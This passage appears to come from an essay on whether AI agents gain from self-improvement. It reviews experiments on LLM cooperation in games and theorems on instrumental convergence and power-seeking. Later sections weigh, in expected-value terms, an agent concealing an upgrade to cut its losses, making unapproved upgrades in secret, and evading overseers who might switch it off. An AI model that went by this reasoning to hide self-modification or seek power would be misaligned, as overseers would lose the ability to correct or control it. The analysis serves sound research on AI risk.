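The evidence that larger models do worse is weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs also differed in the personalities they assigned to the models and in how they added randomness. With three large models and one unit, agents given a cautious personality overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, while those given an optimistic one did so in 89%.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. With four agents and two units, an overload requires requests from at least three agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent games in a category whose members contributed to overloads in only 21% of rounds on average.

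In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) ran a related experiment with seven much smaller models. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, a population that made requests at random caused the fewest overloads. When it could serve more than that, populations of varied agents that learned from experience almost never caused one. But Johnson had already solved much of the problem for the random agents by setting their chance of making a request to the capacity divided by the number of agents.

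Johnson also reports that some agents profited greatly while the system failed. With one unit available, they won 84% of rounds although the system overloaded in about 92%. But holding back during an overload counts as a win, so most of these wins went to agents that got none of the resource. If the resource were charging for electric cars, a car could win often without ever charging.

### Whether newer models follow the pattern

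Most of the reasoning models in the 2025 studies are now outdated, and tests of newer ones don't support a general rule that smarter models cooperate less. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, while cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its smaller ones.

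Affonso tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies, with one trial in each condition, while the cheaper models also played one another, so comparisons between the two sets are rough. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models' behaviour at the end of the game also varied, from continued cooperation to regular defection in the last round. In a game where cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did, all three cooperated almost every time. Older models without reasoning had been less consistent.

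Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found much less cooperation in games played only once. Five recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Unlike Li and Shirado, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so some of the defection may reflect the instructions.

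This experiment is more informative about incentives, because Tewolde and colleagues had every model play with every other. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. GPT-4o averaged −0.13, and the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. A user of GPT-4o would have earned more by switching to any of the newer models. When the researchers simulated users moving to whichever models earned the most, GPT-4o disappeared and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. This is the upgrading dilemma, in which each user gains by switching but the switches leave the population worse off.

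Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), 512 simulated users chose among three recent models and gave them either selfish or public-spirited instructions. Users tended to copy others who earned more. When the agents played in groups of 64, at least 81% of users ended up with selfish instructions, and the groups achieved only 4–23% of the possible welfare, depending on the game. In groups of four, they achieved 57–91%. One reason is that a contributor to a public good gets back a smaller share of its own contribution in a larger group. Users changed their agents' instructions as well as their models, so the decline cannot be attributed to capability alone.

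Some failures to cooperate don't benefit anyone. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies. The copies lost nothing by sending information, and they were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. o3 reached 95% when a program answered every request automatically, so its main problem was withholding information. It gained nothing by doing so, which means self-interest can't explain the failure. Across all eight models tested, general capability did not predict success.

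More information can also reduce cooperation. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it was shown one past round and 25% when it was shown 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however many rounds they were shown.

### Looking further ahead

In theory, too, greater ability can help or harm a group, depending on the game. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, studied players who choose a move by predicting a fixed number of moves ahead. In auctions for search advertising, players who consider only their own next move can reach very inefficient outcomes, while looking two moves ahead guarantees a result within a fixed factor of the best. In one class of resource-sharing games, short-sighted play has such a guarantee, but looking further ahead can lead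 to arbitrarily bad results.

They also studied competing firms that choose how much to produce, like the two in the earlier example that each earn 16. A firm that looks one move ahead considers only its immediate profit. A firm that looks two moves ahead adds its profit after the rival has responded. These are the firms' profits per round once neither wants to change its output:

| | Firm 2 looks one move ahead | Firm 2 looks two moves ahead |
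|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 looks one move ahead | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 |
| Firm 1 looks two moves ahead | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 |

As in the dilemma above, each firm earns more by looking further ahead, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both do it than when neither does. A firm with foresight produces more because it expects its rival to cut back. When both do this, total output rises from 8 to 9, and the price falls from 7 to 6.

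Customers gain more from the lower price than the firms lose, and Mirrokni and colleagues calculate that the combined benefit to firms and customers rises by about 5.5%. An agreement between the firms to stay short-sighted would help them at their customers' expense, much as a price-fixing cartel does. Whether a limit on ability benefits the group can therefore depend on whom we count in it.

### Who would want a limit

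The comparison in *CoopEval* comes closest to measuring an agent's own incentive, and it favours upgrading. The low earnings of all-o1 groups, or of seven copies of o3-mini, give a separate agent no reason to stay less capable, but they matter directly to someone who controls the whole group. A company running all four players in Li and Shirado's game would rather have 3,932 points than 740, so it would choose GPT-4o without needing an agreement with anyone. An AI that cares about the combined results of all its copies, and can upgrade them only together, would make the same choice.

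Separate agents need an agreement, but it doesn't have to limit their abilities. Tewolde and colleagues also let models propose and vote on contracts that paid players for certain actions, or on a mediator that players could allow to choose for them. Contracts raised the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.80, and mediators raised it to 0.70. When simulated users then moved to the models that earned the most, the average rose to almost 1 with either. Competition between users had reduced cooperation without agreements, but increased it with enforceable ones. GPT-4o earned the least under both arrangements, so a user would still have gained by choosing a more capable model.

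## How common the exceptions are across goals and situations

Users in Tewolde and colleagues' simulation gained by switching to more capable models, but Player 2 in Osborne's game loses by learning the state. The claim that self-improvement is usually useful can still be true, however many cases like Player 2's exist, if agents rarely meet them, lose little in them or can easily avoid them.

### A theorem about almost every game

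Nils Bertschinger, David Wolpert and colleagues prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that in almost every game, some small change gives a player more information and makes that player worse off.

They describe a game by a list of numbers, such as the error rates of the players' signals. Both the amount of information a player gets and the player's equilibrium payoff depend on these numbers. Each quantity increases fastest when the numbers change in a particular direction. If the two directions coincide, every small change that increases the information also increases the payoff. If they differ at all, some small change increases the information but lowers the payoff. When at least two numbers can vary freely, the directions are very unlikely to coincide.

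The theorem applies even to an agent acting alone. In the guessing problem, state A has a probability of 0.6, and the signal is right 80% of the time in either state. Suppose a new signal does worse in state A and better in state B:

| | Old signal | New signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the state is A | 80% | 72% |
| Right when the state is B | 80% | 90% |
| Information about the state, in bits | 0.268 | 0.297 |
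| Chance of a correct guess | 80.0% | 79.2% |

The third row gives the mutual information, a standard measure of how much a signal reveals on average. The new signal carries more information but is slightly less useful, because it is less accurate in the state that occurs more often.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, since either signal is better than none. It is also consistent with Blackwell's, which compares a signal with a noisier version of itself, because the old signal is not a noisier version of the new one. An ideal agent acting alone can't lose from changes that only remove noise. In a game with other players, removing noise can hurt, as it hurts a firm that sees its rival's output before choosing its own.

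The theorem says that information *can* hurt, meaning that at least one harmful change exists. It doesn't say how many of the possible changes are harmful. At the old signal, the direction that increases information fastest and the direction that increases the payoff fastest are about 10 degrees apart. If someone picked a small change to the two error rates at random from those that increase the information, it would lower the payoff about 5% of the time. If the angle were one degree, this would happen about 0.6% of the time, and the theorem would still hold. (The percentages also depend on the scale used for the error rates, and nobody picks improvements at random.)

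Bertschinger and colleagues likewise write that a harmful direction almost always exists, so a more important question is what fraction of changes are harmful. They leave that question open, but they show that changes that increase both information and payoff are just as easy to find.

Their example of a road network shows how the average harm depends on how often the harmful situation arises. If nobody uses a new shortcut, each of 4,000 commuters takes 65 minutes to get to work. When everyone knows the shortcut is open, they all take it, clog the roads at either end and need 84 minutes. But if the shortcut is open only one day in ten, and commuters avoid it when they have no news, accurate news only raises the average journey from 65 minutes to 66.9. The harm also depends on everyone having the news, since a single commuter who secretly knew the shortcut was open would get to work in 44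 minutes.

### What a randomly chosen goal would favour

Researchers who study convergent instrumental goals ask a different question about frequency: how likely would an agent be to choose a particular means if we knew nothing about its goal? The best-known theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail.

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. To find out what "most" goals favour, they shuffle the rewards among the states. Suppose the first of two states gives the agent all the possible futures that the second does, once the states are relabelled, and perhaps more. They prove that at least as many shuffles then favour the first state as the second.

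Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three other states and stay in whichever it likes best. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, the highest reward is in the room, so a patient agent would usually enter the room.

This result concerns keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues apply it mainly to shutdown. It supports self-improvement only if improving leads to a state with more possible futures. The agent in the model already follows the best possible policy, so a better mind would not help it. The model could include other people's reactions only as part of its fixed map of states. If an upgrade made others stop cooperating, the upgraded agent might lose some futures as it gained others, and the theorem might not apply.

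Thorstad objects that the count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose that instead of shutting down, the agent enters a "Dreamland" of nine states, where it can move freely but never leave, and only counts sheep. Nine of the twelve final states are now in Dreamland, so three quarters of the shuffles favour going there. Yet a sensible agent would probably see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. In the same way, a modeller could change how many shuffles favour self-improvement by describing life without it in more or less detail.

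Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their goals. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one. Neither upbringing nor AI training assigns values by shuffling them.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also assumed random goals but reached a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and treats her desire for each possible world as a separate random draw. Given any two courses of action, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow concludes that we should not consider her more likely than not to choose to enhance her own mind.

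Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely than chance to keep her present desires, to leave herself more choices later and to choose actions whose results are predictable. Suppose she can bring about one world for certain, bring about another for certain, or toss a coin between two further worlds. If the strength of her desire for each world is drawn at random from a bell curve, she chooses each certain world about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. Cognitive enhancement may be more like the coin toss, because Sia can't foresee what she will decide once she is more intelligent.

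One critic objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action like self-improvement, which is useful because of what the agent can do afterwards. Gallow answered that the results hold for every decision, including a series of choices. But there the even odds apply between complete plans, and many plans can share the same first step. Suppose Sia has ten complete plans. One includes no upgrade, and the other nine begin with the same upgrade but use it differently. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, the odds between any two are even, but there is a 90% chance that her favourite begins with the upgrade.

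Gallow accepts that the number of plans of this kind counts in their favor, but thinks their unpredictability counts against them, and doesn't know which effect would be stronger in a realistic case. The even odds therefore don't show that Sia is as likely to refuse an upgrade as to accept one. It is also doubtful that the value of each world is drawn separately at random, because an agent that values a world with a million paperclips will probably value a world with one fewer almost as much.

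Tarsney (2025) doesn't need that assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

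Tarsney applies this to cognitive self-improvement, which he treats as a way of getting more information out of evidence the agent already has. The agent can ignore free information and so keeps every lottery it had before, a point Tarsney links to Good's theorem. Of the formal arguments here, Tarsney's most directly supports the claim that agents with most goals would improve themselves.

Tarsney's theorem also assumes away most of the exceptions. It requires that the improvement is free, that the agent is certain it will keep its goals and continue to maximise expected utility, and that other people don't react in a way that removes lotteries the agent could otherwise choose. In Osborne's game, if Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows this, Player 1 switches from B to T and Player 2 loses its chance of getting a payoff of 2. Player 2's old lotteries are no longer available, so the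 theorem doesn't imply that it should want to learn the state.

If each of two positions offers something that the other doesn't, the better choice may depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. These are the expected utilities for two kinds of agent:

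| | Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Make one outcome more likely | 0.83 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To predict which position a random agent would choose, we need to know which kind of goal is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem. The problem may arise when an upgrade gives an agent new abilities but makes it lose a partner's help.

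### Having an ability and trying to get it

An ability can be useful to have without being worth the effort and risk of getting it. Sharadin makes this point about resources in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, and argues that an action helps to achieve a goal only in comparison with some alternative. For example, almost whatever Brett wants, he has more reason to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison, but this would be alarming only if he were likely to face that choice.

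For almost any goal, acquiring vast resources is better than acquiring none, but it isn't always better than acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Someone calculating the digits of π could always use more resources, because there are always more digits to calculate. Even so, Sharadin argues that vast resources are harder to get than moderate ones, and that a failed attempt to get them may do more damage.

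Sharadin doesn't discuss self-improvement separately, but the argument also applies to it. An agent that could make a large upgrade now should also compare it with a small upgrade or a later one. An AI that could get modest upgrades openly from its developer would have less to gain by making a large one in secret. This weakens the case for expecting drastic self-improvement more than it weakens the case for expecting some. Thorstad similarly separates the claim that many agents would seek some power from the much stronger claim that they would seek enough to disempower humanity.

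The argument doesn't show that the alternatives are usually better. A large upgrade may take few resources for an AI that is already good at research, and a small upgrade may leave an open-ended goal mostly unachieved. Sharadin asks why anyone should expect most goals to be open-ended, but developers don't choose goals at random, and they may have commercial reasons to build systems that keep looking for better results.

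### How rare an exception has to be

Gallow objects that if "power" means a useful ability with no drawbacks, agents trivially benefit from having it. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents may accept some risk to get it. Suppose failure is worth 0 to an agent and a very powerful position is worth 1. An agent that can otherwise expect 0.2 should try for power only if the chance of failure is below 80%, and one that can otherwise expect 0.9 should try only if that chance is below 10%.

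A similar calculation shows how common the exceptions must be to outweigh the benefits of self-improvement. Suppose an improvement gains an agent 10 in ordinary situations and loses it 40 in exceptional ones, and let p be the probability of an exceptional situation. The expected gain is

10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 10 − 50p

which is positive if p is below 0.2. If the agent can hide its improvement well enough to halve the loss, the expected gain is 10 − 30p, and the threshold rises to one third. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 990, exceptions with a probability of just over 1% would be enough to make the improvement a bad choice. Counting exceptions without measuring them therefore can't settle whether an agent should improve itself.

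So far the agent has had to choose between improving now and never improving. It may also be able to wait until it knows what kind of situation it is in. Suppose waiting reduces the possible gain from 10 to 7. An agent that waits will improve only if the situation turns out to be ordinary, so waiting is worth 7 × (1 − p). These are the probabilities below which the agent should improve now:

| | If the alternative is never improving | If the alternative is waiting |
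|---|---|---|
| Full loss of 40 | 20% | 7% |
| Concealment halves the loss to 20 | 33% | 13% |

If p is 15% and the loss is 40, improving now is worth 2.5 and waiting is worth 5.95. Improving now is better than never improving, but the agent should still wait.

Waiting is less attractive if the agent can undo the improvement. Suppose it can reverse the change as soon as trouble appears, after losing only 2. Improving now is then worth 8.2 when p is 15%, more than the 5.95 from waiting. But some changes are hard to reverse. Other parties may keep distrusting the agent if they know it could upgrade itself again, and an agent whose goals have changed may not want its old ones back.

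Competition can also remove the benefit of waiting. If a rival would take the whole gain while the agent waits, the threshold returns to 20%. An agent in a race may therefore have to accept a risk it would otherwise avoid, even though rivals are also one of the main reasons self-improvement can be dangerous.

### Where to expect the exceptions

Exceptions are more likely in some situations than in others. Many depend on others noticing that an agent has improved and responding in a way that hurts it. These should be most common when the agent has several rivals of similar power who can see what it does, because it needs their cooperation or restraint but can't force them to give it, and each rival is strong enough for its response to matter.

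Tarsney similarly expects convergence to be a poor guide to how AIs would behave in a world with many centres of power. Even the most powerful people today can't get close to absolute power. Trying is usually very risky and rules out some good alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

Close oversight can have the same effect as rivals. An overseer who notices an unapproved upgrade may restrict the agent or switch it off, and frequent inspections make such an upgrade harder to hide. But a developer that wants its AI to improve has no reason to punish an upgrade it has approved, and may replace an AI that refuses it.

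These exceptions should be rare for an agent that has no rivals and can improve itself in private, because no one can withdraw cooperation or threaten it in response. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would let them achieve almost any goal. Bostrom's first superintelligence is an extreme case of such an agent.

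Because of this clustering, an average over all situations can be misleading. Suppose one situation in 20 involves visible rivals of similar power, and improvement backfires in 60% of those situations and 2% of all others. Overall, it backfires in 4.9% of situations, which is below the 20% threshold, so an agent that didn't know its situation should improve. But an agent that knew it was among such rivals would expect to lose 20 by improving.

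Other exceptions don't depend on rivals or overseers. An agent may doubt that it will keep its goals after an upgrade, or that it will reason well with its new abilities, and these doubts apply in every situation. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that an upgrade will backfire in this way, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 40, it should refuse the upgrade even if it has no rivals.
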